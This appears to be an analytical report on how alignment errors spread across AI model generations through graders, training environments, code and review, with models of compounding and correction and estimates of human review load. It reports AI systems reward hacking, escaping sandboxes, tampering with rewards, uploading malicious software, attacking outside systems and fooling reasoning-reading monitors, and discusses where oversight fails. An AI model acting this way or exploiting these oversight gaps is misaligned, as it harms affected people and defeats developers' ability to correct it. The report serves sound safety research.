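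The habit then spread to answers given without that personality. Some of the model's output went back into fine-tuning data, and OpenAI found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in the data for GPT-5.5. OpenAI removed the reward and filtered the data, but GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, so it picked up the habit too. OpenAI doesn't say whether a model gave the reward, so this is firm evidence that a reward can start a habit that later models pick up, but weaker evidence about AI graders. A slight tendency to overstate results could spread in the same way and take much longer to find, because it is harder to notice and count than the word "goblin".

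Laboratory experiments show that an AI grader's hidden preferences can also pass to the model it helps train. In *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026) had a neutral student model write several number sequences for each prompt. A second copy of the same model, instructed to love cats, lions or pandas, scored each sequence by how much that instruction raised its probability. Training the student to prefer the highest-scoring sequence over the lowest increased its preference for the grader's animal, and training it on swapped labels reduced that preference. This is good evidence that the labels carried the preference, although the effect was weak for pandas and the researchers tested only one small model. In some cases, a second round of grading and training strengthened the effect.

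That judge was artificial, because the researchers subtracted a neutral judge's scores to isolate the bias. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) used a standard form of reinforcement learning with the judge's whole score as the reward. They tested 48 combinations of student, judge, type of text and pair of animals, and detected transfer in 17. The judges' biases showed in small differences in scoring, such as a preference for invented words that shared letters with their animal's name. When Kim and Choi removed only the part of the reward that differed between two judges, the transfer stopped.

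These effects were small. They typically changed the relative likelihood of two animals' names by about 7%, and in several combinations the student's actual choices barely changed. Kim and Choi also tested judges that favored rude, harsh or persuasive answers, and found that undesirable tendencies could reach the student's answers. They detected no transfer from judges from a different model family, which is a reason for a lab to use an unrelated model as its grader.

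Some grader flaws are much larger than a hidden preference. In emergent misalignment, training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly in unrelated situations. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026) finds that this also happens in reward models, which score other models' answers during training, and that they lose little general ability. A reward model could therefore pass an ordinary quality test and then mistrain every model whose answers it scores.

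### Training environments and tests

An environment is a task together with the program that scores attempts at it. If an agent builds one carelessly, it may leave the next model an opening for reward hacking. The builder's carelessness then leads to dishonesty in its successor, which an assessor would miss by checking the new model only for the builder's own faults.

Magistrali and colleagues cite a November 2025 study by Anthropic researchers led by MacDiarmid, *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, for the finding that reward hacking in production environments can lead to broader misalignment. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a similar, later test. The company deliberately trained a large Claude model on 80 real environments where models had cheated, or where reviewers had found that models could cheat. In simulations,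 the resulting model was strongly motivated to get high scores. It tried to break out of its sandbox (the closed computing environment meant to contain it), attacked simulated companies and tampered with its own reward. The same model before this training, and several public Claude models, didn't behave as badly.

The experiment shows that when a model learns a bad lesson about scoring, the effects can spread well beyond the tasks where it learned it. But the 80 flawed environments were an unusually bad training set, and another AI model simulated the results of all the trained model's actions. The experiment therefore can't show how much harm a few flawed environments would do in a normal training run.

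Normal training runs do contain some errors. In February 2026, Anthropic discarded three days of Mythos Preview's training after the model began writing notes to "the reviewer", even on tasks where nobody had mentioned one. By spring the company was producing training environments faster than it could check them. It froze changes for about a month and flagged more than 10% of the environments in its production mix for problems ranging from reward hacking to broken tasks. Anthropic doesn't say how many of these a model had built. At OpenAI, agents sometimes complete such work unaided, so models probably build at least some environments now.

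Reward hacking doesn't explain every failure. Anthropic later assessed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during tests. It looked for the origin of what it calls biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue its task. It found no single cause, and the behaviour didn't become more common over the training runs, which suggests that the models weren't learning it directly from the training environments.

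Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, studied agents that keep changing themselves in response to experience. They use "misevolution" to mean that such an agent becomes less safe without anyone intending it. In one method they tested, a single model alternates between inventing coding tasks and solving them. Every model they examined did worse on safety tests after training on its own data, even though the data contained nothing explicitly harmful. The decline was gradual where they tracked it over 200 training steps. They compared each model only with its earlier self, so the results can't show whether tasks written by people would have done less damage.

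### Code and infrastructure

Models also write the software that trains, tests and monitors their successors. A bug in that software can change what a model learns even if the data, graders and environments are sound.

Anthropic has made this kind of error more than once. It tries to keep a model's chain of thought, the reasoning the model writes before it answers, hidden from the program that assigns rewards, because a model rewarded for reasoning that looks good may learn to hide how it really reached an answer. According to *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, one technical error exposed about 8% of the chains of thought in Mythos Preview's training and went unnoticed for so long that it also affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. A separate, smaller error had already exposed some of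 Opus 4.6's reasoning. Redwood Research argues that Anthropic should have changed its process after that earlier error.

Anthropic traced the leak to several misconfigurations and found other problems caused by messy code that had built up over time. No one has said publicly whether a person or a model wrote the faulty parts, so this isn't proof that one model harmed another. The case shows how one mistake in shared code can reach three models. This mistake could also have made others harder to find, since staff read chains of thought to learn why a model misbehaved.

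In a test closer to models' own contributions, Shao and colleagues gave agents an innocent task that might involve writing a tool, then a similar task with a security risk. On average, the agents behaved unsafely in 65.5% of cases, either because the tool was insecure or because they used a secure one without the necessary checks. In another test, agents had to decide whether to adopt public software in which the researchers had hidden malicious code. The most careful model refused only 7.28% of the time, but 69% of the time when instructed to assess safety first. The models were from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may well be better, but the large effect of a single instruction suggests that some failures come from agents' instructions rather than their abilities.

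Agents can also leave notes for later agents. Shao and colleagues let a coding agent store strategies from its past work, then gave it harmful requests. It refused 99.4% of them without the notes and 54.4% with them. A simulated customer-service agent was stable for about 50 rounds, then granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating and started giving refunds too freely. Neither model's weights had changed, so a lab that tests each new model but never examines the notes its agents share would miss this kind of change.

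### The choice of research direction

An AI system that helps choose what to study could pass on an error by leaving something out. Suppose it ranks projects by how much they are likely to raise benchmark scores. It might recommend little work on honesty, because honesty is harder to score, and the next model would be slightly less honest even though nobody had made a bad change to it. An assessor would have to look for projects that nobody ran, perhaps by comparing the system's recommendations with a list that researchers drew up independently.

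No experiment has shown this happening to a lab's research programme. The closest experiment is again by Shao and colleagues, who used an automated search to find the best way to organise an agent's work on coding problems. The search scored arrangements only on coding performance and selected a seemingly harmless one that produced three answers and combined them. With this arrangement, the share of harmful coding requests that the agent refused fell from 36.3% to 5.6%, partly because the combining step favoured more detailed answers, which were sometimes more harmful.

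The experiment supports the general worry that a system can lose a quality nobody asked it to keep. It provides little evidence about research strategy, which takes judgement over months. At OpenAI, agents still do very little high-level planning, so this route matters less now than the others. It would matter much more if labs automated that planning.

### Why automation makes errors spread and coincide

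If one engineer misunderstands a safety rule, the damage is mostly limited to that engineer's work, and a colleague may notice. But a lab may run thousands of copies of one model. If the model misunderstands the rule, every copy is likely to, including the copies that check the others' work.

Suppose three reviewers each miss 20% of serious flaws. If their mistakes are independent, only 0.8% of those flaws will get past all three (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008). If they miss exactly the same flaws, 20% will get past all three, and the second and third reviewers add nothing.

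Real checkers fall somewhere between these extremes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured how far the mistakes of ten AI judges coincided. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.21, where 0 means no relation and 1 means identical errors. That sounds low, but it made the ten judges worth only about 3.5 independent ones. A standard formula gives this result. If *n* judges have an average error correlation of *r*, then:

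equivalent independent judges = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*)

For ten judges and a correlation of 0.21, that is 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.21) = 3.5. The table uses the same formula for a much larger group and adds an illustrative correlation of 0.9, which near-identical copies might have.

| Correlation between errors | Ten checkers are worth | A thousand checkers are worth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 1,000 |
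| 0.21 | 3.5 | 4.7 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

Adding checkers helps very little once their errors are correlated. At a correlation of 0.21, a thousand judges are barely better than ten, and no number of them would be as good as five independent ones. Copies of one model don't behave exactly alike, because their answers vary at random and a lab can give them different instructions or information. This variation helps with occasional mistakes, but much less with things the model consistently gets wrong.

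A lab could use other companies' models as checkers, but this may help less than it seems. Hossain and colleagues found stronger correlations among the most accurate frontier judges, even those from different companies. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) likewise finds that errors coincide more among accurate models and among models with the same developer or architecture, and *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) finds that mistakes become more similar as models become more capable. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), even two different kinds of AI judge tended to make mistakes on the same cases. So an unrelated model is a good defence against hidden preferences like those Kim and Choi studied, but a weaker one against ordinary mistakes.

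Human reviewers share blind spots too, especially if they trained together or work under the same deadline. But they differ in experience and in what they notice, and one can remain unconvinced while everyone else agrees. An assessor shouldn't assume that human errors are independent. The assessor could test both human and AI reviewers by planting known flaws and recording which reviewers miss which ones.

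A monitor can also adopt an error from the model it is checking. In the most worrying of Anthropic's four incidents, Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to a public repository while repeatedly writing that its surroundings were simulated. Anthropic later showed the transcript to new automated monitors that read a model's reasoning, and they missed the danger because they accepted that reasoning. Other monitors, which could block actions as they happened, reliably detected the same kind of behaviour.

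### Accidents and deliberate interference

A model can pass on an alignment error by any of these routes without trying to influence its successor. In the experiments, researchers planted the trait, and the teacher or judge model passed it on as a side effect of doing its task. Interference would be deliberate if a model knowingly used its role in the research to shape a later model against its developers' wishes.

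There is much less evidence that models would try to pass their goals on to their successors. Magistrali and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Greenblatt and colleagues in which models changed their output during training to preserve a goal. That study concerned the models' own training, so it does not show that a model would interfere with its successor's. In the four incidents, Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task and no attempt to evade oversight. But all four were cybersecurity tests, where a model has little opportunity to influence a successor.

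How an assessor should check for an alignment error depends on whether the model introduced it by accident or on purpose. An accidental flaw doesn't avoid inspection, so a random sample of the model's work gives a fair estimate of how common it is. A model that interfered on purpose might behave well wherever it expected a check, which would make a clean sample much weaker evidence. A lab that takes this possibility seriously needs protections that work even if the model is uncooperative. For example, it can limit what a model can change in its successor's training and have people or an unrelated model approve those changes.

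### Models can also remove flaws

Corrections can reach later models by the same routes. A model can filter bad examples out of the training data and find bugs in the code. OpenAI used Codex to compare answers with and without goblins, and the comparison revealed the reward responsible for them. At Anthropic, automated monitors correctly flagged some flawed environments, but human reviewers dismissed the warnings as false alarms. A lab that corrects one model also corrects every copy of it, which is far easier than retraining a thousand employees.

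There is some evidence that later models improve. Anthropic simulated part of the Mythos 5 incident, and Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. The newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so roughly 30% of the time. Biased reasoning has also declined across Anthropic's production models, and more alignment training reduced it further. These results are evidence against the idea that errors simply accumulate, but 30% is still high, and a simulation may not predict what a model would do in a real system.

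Researchers are also getting better at removing traits they didn't know about. In *Defence against the dark arts of distillation*, Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026) compare the changes that several datasets from one teacher make to a student's weights. The datasets cover different tasks but carry the same hidden trait, so whatever the changes have in common points to the trait. The method recovered hidden animal preferences without labels and suppressed them with almost no loss in the student's other abilities. It is promising but covers only teachers and students that share a base model.

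Repairs are often incomplete. When Shao and colleagues gave one self-trained model extra safety training, its score rose from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its level before self-training. A person or system also has to notice a flaw before it can be removed, but the flaw passes to later models whether or not that happens. Anthropic's pre-release tests did not detect misalignment as severe as that in the four incidents.

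An assessor can therefore learn a lot by checking whether the next model had already started training when a lab found each flaw. Anthropic caught Mythos Preview's notes to "the reviewer" in time to discard three days of work, whereas OpenAI found the source of the goblins only after GPT-5.5 had started training. If a growing share of flaws is found after the next model has started training, the lab's checks are falling behind its research, no matter how many flaws its models remove.

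## Calculating whether errors grow or die out over generations

Some flaws pass from one model to the next, and labs remove others in between. Whether alignment errors build up over many generations depends on which happens faster. Clark's essay includes a short calculation of how errors compound, but it does not account for labs removing them.

### Clark's calculation and its assumptions

Clark imagines an alignment technique that is 99.9% accurate each time a lab applies it. After *n* generations the accuracy is 0.999ⁿ, which is 95.1% after 50 generations and about 60.6% after 500 (Clark gives 60.5%). He concludes that things can go wrong quickly unless the technique is "100% accurate" and there is a theoretical reason to expect it to stay accurate as systems get smarter.

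The 99.9% figure is an example, not a measurement, and the result depends heavily on it. A technique that is 99% accurate falls to 60.5% accuracy after only 50 generations. How quickly accuracy falls also depends on how long a generation lasts. At four months each, 50 generations take almost 17 years and 500 take 167 years, so an error rate of 0.1% would do little damage by compounding unless labs built new models much faster.

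The calculation also assumes that the error rate stays constant. Clark doubts this, warning that today's techniques may fail once AI systems are much smarter than their supervisors. If the error rate started at 0.1% and doubled every ten generations, accuracy after 50 generations would be about 73%, compared with 95% at a constant rate.

Multiplying the accuracies treats each generation's errors as independent, so each new model fails in new situations. If every model failed in the same 0.1% of situations, accuracy would stay at 99.9% however many models the lab built. Real errors probably fall between these two cases, because successive models share some of their code, data and graders.

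"Accuracy" is also ambiguous. If it means the chance that a model is aligned at all, 60.6% implies a roughly 40% chance that the lab has a badly misaligned model. If it means the share of a model's behaviour that is acceptable, the model misbehaves about 40% of the time, and staff would almost certainly notice.

Neither meaning captures how serious the failures are. RohanS (2026), in *Does most AI x-risk come from mostly-aligned models?*, is about 90% confident that current AIs do roughly what their developers and users intend on the vast majority of inputs. But he believes that misaligned behaviour on the few remaining inputs could carry a more than 10% risk of human extinction or a similar catastrophe. Owen Cotton-Barratt, commenting on the idea, instead thinks most of the risk comes from AIs that consistently have large unintended goals, although rare lapses make such AIs more likely to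 arise. The disagreement matters here because a 0.1% error rate could mean an occasional rude answer or an occasional attempt to sabotage a training run, and only the sabotage would be an emergency.

### Adding correction

Clark's most important omission is correction. The following model, which is this report's own illustration, adds it:

x′ = (1 − *c*)(*g*·*x* + *e*)

Here *x* is the share of tasks on which the current model shows a flaw, and *x′* is the share for its successor. The growth factor *g* is how many times as common the flaw would become in the successor without correction. New errors add *e* to that share. The lab then removes a share *c* of the total before the successor starts work.

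Each generation therefore multiplies the existing flaw by *g*(1 − *c*) and adds (1 − *c*)*e*. If *g*(1 − *c*) is below 1, the inherited part shrinks each time, until the shrinkage exactly balances the new errors. Setting x′ equal to *x* gives the level at which this happens:

*x* = (1 − *c*)*e* / (1 − *g*(1 − *c*))

If *g*(1 − *c*) is 1 or more, no such level exists and the flaw keeps growing.

Suppose a flaw becomes 1.2 times as common with each generation (*g* = 1.2) and new errors add 0.1% of tasks (*e* = 0.001). If the lab removes 10% of the total (*c* = 0.1), then *g*(1 − *c*) = 1.2 × 0.9 = 1.08, and the flaw grows by 8% a generation even before new errors are added. If the lab removes 30%, then *g*(1 − *c*) = 1.2 × 0.7 = 0.84, and the flaw settles at 0.0007 / 0.16, or about 0.44% of tasks. The table shows both cases, starting from a model with no flaw, and compares them with Clark's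 calculation.

| Generations | Clark: no correction, no growth in transmission | Lab removes 10% | Lab removes 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10% | 0.09% | 0.07% |
| 5 | 0.50% | 0.53% | 0.25% |
| 10 | 1.0% | 1.3% | 0.36% |
| 20 | 2.0% | 4.1% | 0.42% |
| 50 | 4.9% | 52% | 0.44% |

The 10% case eventually passes 100%, which is impossible for a share of tasks, so a real flaw would level off or become obvious first. The calculation is more informative about the early generations. After five generations, 1,000 test tasks would reveal about five failures in one lab and two or three in the other. Chance could easily produce that difference, so a lab whose errors were growing could look much like one whose errors were under control.

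In this model a technique doesn't have to be 100% accurate, because with *g* at 1.2 the lab only has to remove more than a sixth of the flaws in each generation (1 − 1/1.2 = 0.167). Whether the flaw settles doesn't depend on the rate of new errors, *e*, which is the only thing Clark's calculation varies. Halving *e* in the 30% case halves the final level to 0.22%, while in the 10% case it only delays the growth.

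Clark's second condition, that accuracy must hold up as systems get smarter, is much easier to defend than the first. A lab that removes 30% of flaws today might remove only 10% once its models' mistakes are harder to recognise, and errors that had levelled off would start growing again. The margin can also be thin. If the lab removes 20%, the flaw settles at 2%, more than four times its level at 30%.

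### Inherited flaws may be harder to remove

The nearest published figure to *c* from a production lab comes from Anthropic, where Claude now reviews every proposed change to the company's code. Anthropic found in a retrospective check that this review would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai before they reached users. If labs removed alignment errors at that rate, the errors would die out as long as *g* stayed below 1.5.

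But these were code bugs, which are often easier to recognise than a bad goal or habit. Anthropic could also count only bugs that had caused an incident, so the figure leaves out bugs nobody had traced. The figure may also be too low, because *c* should include everything that people and AI systems remove together, and people had already removed some bugs before these ones got past them.

A single correction rate may also be too simple, because a checker could miss flaws it shares with the model it is checking. MINT Research's *Alignment and Control* (2026) describes a test of this by Raffaello Fornasiere and colleagues, who used activation oracles, which are models trained to describe another model's internal activity in words. They built oracles from two versions of the open model OLMo-2, one fixated on Italian food and the other on military submarines. Each oracle was poor at detecting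 the fixation of the model it was built from but caught the other model's. They found the same pattern in 20 models that each had a secret word.

These were artificial fixations, but if real flaws behave similarly, a lab could be good at removing new errors and bad at removing inherited ones. Suppose it removes 90% of new errors but only 10% of inherited ones. With *g* at 1.2, the inherited flaw still grows by 8% a generation. Catching new errors gives the lab more time, but only the removal rate for inherited flaws determines whether the total levels off. An assessor who receives one overall figure for errors caught should ask the lab for separate figures for new and inherited errors.

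### How many generations a flaw reaches before anyone notices

Until someone finds a flaw, *c* for that flaw is zero, unless the lab removes some of it by luck. The number of generations the flaw reaches in the meantime is:

generations reached = detection lag / generation interval

The detection lag is the time between the flaw first appearing and someone recognising it. The generation interval is the time between one model starting to help with research and its successor doing so. A six-month lag covers 1.5 generations if the interval is four months, and 3 if it is two months. (With a lag of 1.5 generations, the flaw reaches either one or two successors, depending on when it first appears.) At *g* = 1.2, the flaw would be about 1.3 times as common after 1.5 generations and 1.7 times as common after 3. With the shorter interval, the lab would also have more models to repair and more of their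 work to check.

Faster research can make errors spread further, even if staff find them as quickly as before, because it can shorten the interval between new models. If each new model is as big an improvement as the last, a doubling of pace like the one METR estimates for Anthropic would halve that interval. If the lab makes bigger improvements instead, the interval need not change.

The interval between model generations at Anthropic may already be short. According to METR's dates, reported by The Indian Express, the company finished training its three unreleased models in July 2026 (Model 2), August–September (Model 3) and September–October (Model 4). That is about one new model every four to six weeks, and at that rate a six-month lag would cover four to six generations.

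That is probably too many, because these three models may not be successive generations. Anthropic may have trained them partly at the same time, in which case Model 3 could have contributed little to Model 4. The models also include variants. Thezvi's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* reports that Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic has since released, is a version of Model 3, and that Models 3 and 4 are reasonably close in capability. The dates also show when training finished, not when each model began to help with research. To establish the real interval, an assessor would need a record of which of the lab's models wrote data, graded answers or built environments for which others, and when.

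There is less evidence about detection lags. In Cybernews' *AI builds its own successors*, Thomas Cao, a professor of technology policy at Tufts University, proposes measuring oversight by how long engineers take to notice a problem and recognise how serious it could be. Including both steps is useful because a flaw can still spread after someone notices it, as it could when reviewers at Anthropic dismissed correct warnings about flawed training environments.

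Some errors take many months to detect. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026) explains that Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in one of its classifiers, the programs that screen for dangerous uses of a model. This fault was in a safeguard and was not passed from one model to another, but an alignment error that stayed hidden for as long would reach almost three generations of models if each lasted four months, and more than five if each lasted two.

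Other detection lags are shorter, but only because an outsider noticed the problem. The National Law Review's *When AI Runs Itself* reports that more than 1,200 AI agents escaped from a developer's test environment and attacked other companies' systems, and that the developer didn't detect this until one of the targets began tracking the attack. An alignment error that affects only the next model's training has no outside victim to report it, so it could go undetected for much longer. The average lag a lab reports will also be too low, because it can't include flaws nobody has found yet.

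A lab can reduce the number of generations a flaw reaches by finding it sooner or by waiting longer before using the next model. OpenAI has waited, at least briefly. According to Cybernews, the company delayed relevant training runs after its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face, and paused its most advanced reinforcement learning after another agent reached the internet in September. Pausing gives staff time to look for flaws, but it helps only with the ones they find.

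### Two possible futures

*When AI builds itself*, by Anthropic, describes two possible outcomes for alignment if AI systems design their own successors. In one, the rare misalignment in today's models compounds, becoming more frequent and less understood until people lose control. In the other, models are aligned enough, and good enough at research, to find solutions people haven't found, or wise enough to halt development if they can't. Anthropic says people may be unable to build and verify the tools needed to tell which is happening.

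In the first future, *g*(1 − *c*) is above 1, and *c* falls as people understand less. In the second, better alignment research raises *c*, or lowers *g* and *e*, and the errors shrink. The same process could produce either future if models do much of the checking. Suppose that models remove 30% of flaws when fewer than 1% of their own actions are flawed, but only 10% when more are, because flawed models make worse checkers. With the same *g* and *e* as before, a lab whose models start with 0.2% of their actions flawed settles at 0.44%. A lab that starts at 2% gets steadily worse using the same methods. If checking works at all like this, the outcome depends heavily on how flawed the first models are that a lab trusts with alignment work.

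Halting is harder to represent, because it means there is no next generation. The usual argument for it is that an AI would hesitate to build a successor whose goals might differ from its own. frmsaul (*Alignment might be hard for us and easy for them*, 2026) thinks AIs could well refuse for this reason but gives reasons they might go ahead. One is that an AI's values may be "wider" than people's. People would hate a future that lacked even one of the things they care about. An AI might be satisfied with many more kinds of future, so it could tolerate a successor with somewhat different goals.

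This is a good objection. Another is that an AI that halts to protect its own goals protects people only if those goals are good. The model also has to notice that something is wrong, and the oracle experiment suggests that this is hardest for flaws it has inherited. Even if it notices and halts, managers might treat its refusal as a fault and train the next version to comply. Relying on halting as a safeguard would require evidence that models halt for the right reasons and that the lab would listen.

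### What would decide between them

To tell which future is more likely, an assessor would need to know *g*, *c* for inherited and new flaws separately, the detection lag and the generation interval, and how each changes as models improve. The new-error rate *e* affects how bad the errors get more than whether they grow or die out. No lab has published these quantities for alignment errors in its production models. The National Law Review reports that one lab concedes it doesn't yet know how to reach full, aligned recursive self-improvement safely.

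Existing evidence is mixed. Vo and colleagues found that an owl preference weakened from model to model, which suggests a *g* below 1, but Magistrali and colleagues found that a second round of grading strengthened some of the preferences they studied. In Anthropic's simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, newer models acted harmfully less than half as often as Mythos 5. If we count this as one generation, *g*(1 − *c*) is about 0.4, which is below 1. But Anthropic already knew about this flaw, and flaws that nobody is looking for are the most likely to grow.

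A lab could measure *g* and *c* by planting a harmless habit in a small model and training two successors from it, one with the lab's normal checks and one without. The people or systems doing the checks shouldn't be told what to look for. If the habit appears in 10% of the first model's answers, 12% of the unchecked successor's and 8.4% of the checked one's, then *g* is 1.2 and *c* is 0.3 (1 − 8.4/12), assuming that few new cases arise by chance. The lab should repeat this with several habits and training runs, since transfer varied widely between identical runs in Dang and colleagues' experiments. A planted habit may still be easier or harder to remove than a real flaw, and the test wouldn't show what happens if a model tries to hide one.

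## Estimating whether people can still review the work

People have limited time to look for flaws in what a lab's agents produce. To judge whether they can keep up, an assessor needs to know how many agents the lab runs, how much each one produces, what share of that output needs review, and how much one reviewer can read. These figures combine like this:

load ratio = (agents × output per agent × share needing review) / (reviewers × amount one reviewer can read)

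At a ratio of 1 or less, people can read everything that needs review. At 50, they can read only a fiftieth of it.

### Lermen's compression ratio

In *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks*, Simon Lermen (2026) calculates this ratio for a lab that has automated its research. He calls it the compression ratio because the agents' output would have to be that many times shorter for people to read it all.

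In one scenario, 10,000 agents each write 1,000 tokens a second, which adds up to about 864 billion tokens a day. A thousand researchers who each read 250 words a minute for 40 hours a week can read an average of about 86 million words a day. If a token counts as a word, the agents write about 10,000 times as much as the researchers can read.

Lermen expects the ratio of agents to reviewers to grow. The world's AI computing capacity has doubled every seven months since 2022. If the number of agents rises with it and the number of reviewers stays at 1,000, the ratio will reach about a million by September 2030. More efficient algorithms would raise it further.

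The assumed speed is probably too high. It comes from an Nvidia demonstration with one open model, and a lab's agents may write more slowly or spend hours waiting for experiments, though Lermen expects other agents to use the compute while one waits. He also counts everything the agents write, including abandoned attempts, whereas human engineers aren't expected to submit all their thinking for review. How much this matters depends on the purpose of the review. A reviewer looking for bugs mostly needs the finished code, but one checking whether an agent tried something forbidden also has to look at the steps it took.

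### Anthropic's 30,000 agents

According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform in August 2026. The table starts with Lermen's assumptions, and each later row changes one more. The number of agents is Anthropic's figure, and the other changes are illustrative.

| Assumption | Load ratio |
|---|---|
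| Lermen's estimate: 10,000 agents, 1,000 tokens a second each, 1,000 people reading 40 hours a week | 10,000 |
| 30,000 agents | 30,000 |
| Each agent averages 30 tokens a second, including waiting time | 900 |
| People read for 10 hours a week, because they have other work | 3,600 |
| Only 1% of the output needs review | 36 |

The answer ranges from 36 to 30,000 and depends most on the share needing review, which is a judgement. Even the lowest figure is far above 1. Anthropic would need 36,000 people, each reading for ten hours a week, to read everything in the last row. Code takes longer to read than ordinary prose, so 250 words a minute is a generous assumption.

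Counting decisions instead of words gives a similar result. Anthropic analysed more than a billion decisions by its research and engineering agents in August. Checking them at ten seconds each would take 2.8 million hours, a month's full-time work for about 16,000 people.

Anthropic therefore leaves nearly all of this checking to software. One monitor examines every action before an agent carries it out, and it blocked about one decision in 47,000, or roughly 21,000 in August. Another system examines transcripts, the records of what agents did, and flags about 100,000 a week for further automated review. About 50 a week reach a person. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the system flags one or two transcripts per thousand. That implies there are 50 to 100 million transcripts a week and that people see about one in every one to two million.

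If each of the 50 cases takes an hour, reviewing them takes little more than one full-time job, so Anthropic could have people read many more. The automated review that selects the cases is a bigger risk. If it wrongly dismisses one flagged transcript in a thousand, about 100 real problems a week never reach a person, twice the number of cases people review. An assessor should ask Anthropic for that error rate, and could check it by having people read a random sample of the dismissed cases.

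Individual researchers also check the agents they direct. OpenAI reported that by mid-August its research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, counting eight hours of running time as a workday. A researcher with an average share would have about 25 hours of agent work to supervise each day. If they spent two hours a day on review, they would have to check more than 12 hours of agent work per hour. Some researchers have far more to check, since the top tenth use more than $7,000 worth of tokens a day, compared with just over $600 for the median researcher.

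The work to review can also arrive all at once. METR investigated the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face and found in August 2026 that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. OpenAI found on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face disclosed the attack, that its agents were probably responsible. At a minute each, one person would need 29 working weeks to read the messages and files, and 1,200 agents is only 4% of the number Anthropic runs at any one time. Reading one alarming message could be enough to stop such an attack, but a monitor would have to pick it out from the rest.

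### What happened to code review

The best evidence about real reviewers comes from software code review, in which an engineer reads a colleague's proposed change before the company adds it to the codebase. Code review is now a bottleneck at Anthropic, where one employee describes days when "everything breaks and I don't understand why".

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) follows another company through the same change. In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software firm set engineers the goal of using AI to double their merged pull requests within a year. The researchers studied 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The company reached its target in the tenth month, when the average active developer opened 44.3 pull requests, compared with 21.2 a month in early 2025. After allowing for changes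 that affected everyone at the company, the researchers attribute a gain of about 1.5 times to AI.

| Measure | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests, relative to early 2025 | 1 | 3.1 |
| People acting as reviewers, relative to early 2025 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Share reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Share on which a human reviewer wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Share reviewed by AI | 19% | 84% |

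The percentages understate the change because the total number of pull requests grew so much. For every 100 pull requests before, there are now 310, and the number with no human review rose from about 11 to about 99, a ninefold increase. Human reviewers commented on about 65 pull requests for every 39 before, but that increase was far too small to keep up with the total. Most of their additional reviews were approvals without comment.

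At the company, the share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly. Within two weeks of an AI-written change, developers were no more likely to follow it with a bug fix than with a new feature. These results are evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but the measures miss defects that surface later and code that is hard to maintain. The results are less reassuring for a frontier lab, where a flaw in training data may not show until the next model has finished training.

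Review has also thinned in open-source AI projects. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) examined projects from 224 organisations. Between early 2024 and mid-2026, the typical regular contributor's code output rose by 183%. People still reviewed about 80% of the changes with no detectable AI use, but wrote less than half as many comments per thousand lines as before. On changes with detectable AI use, that rate was 36% of the early-2024 level. Accounts that merged 300 or more pull requests in a quarter received human review for fewer than 30% of them. Fewer comments might partly reflect cleaner code, so the figures suggest, but don't prove, that people are paying less attention.

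Frontier labs don't publish comparable figures, but Bodkin and colleagues quote two OpenAI researchers. Daniel Selsam writes, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore", and a pseudonymous colleague, roon, thinks people were still reading the code one or one and a half model generations ago. Two accounts aren't enough to establish what happens across a whole lab. Bodkin and colleagues also cite randomized experiments by Shen and Tamkin, in which developers who used AI while learning a new programming library became worse at understanding, reading and debugging code. If the same happens at labs, each reviewer will be able to properly check less work while the output grows.

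### Reading a random sample

People who can't read everything can read a random selection. If a share *f* of the work has a flaw, the number of items they must read to have a probability *P* of finding at least one flawed item is:

items to read = ln(1 − *P*) / ln(1 − *f*)

Bodkin and colleagues use this calculation for their proposed comprehension audits. Independent auditors would choose a piece of research and question the people responsible for it, who would have to explain it without help from AI. If people fail to understand a quarter of their projects, 17 random audits give a 99% chance of catching at least one failure. The first three rows of the table are theirs, and the other two apply the same formula to rarer flaws.

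| Share of work with the flaw | Items for a 90% chance | Items for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 9 | 17 |
| 10% | 22 | 44 |
| 5% | 45 | 90 |
| 0.1% | 2,302 | 4,603 |
| One in a million | 2.3 million | 4.6 million |

Checking a sample of the work takes little effort and can reveal that staff no longer understand their own work, but it is almost useless for finding a single act of sabotage. The chance of detecting a common problem depends on the size of the sample, not the fraction of the work it covers, so a lab whose output grows tenfold can keep the same sample size and detect common problems equally well.

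The formula also assumes that reviewers recognise every flaw in the items they read. If they recognise only half, they need to read about twice as many items. They may need a different method if the harm comes from many small changes that each look harmless.

### Reading only the high-stakes changes

A lab can instead have people review only the changes that could do the most damage, such as those to reward programs, monitors or agents' permissions. This can greatly reduce the reviewers' workload, and it probably uses experts' time better than reviewing a random sample. But someone has to decide which changes are high-stakes before anyone has read them properly.

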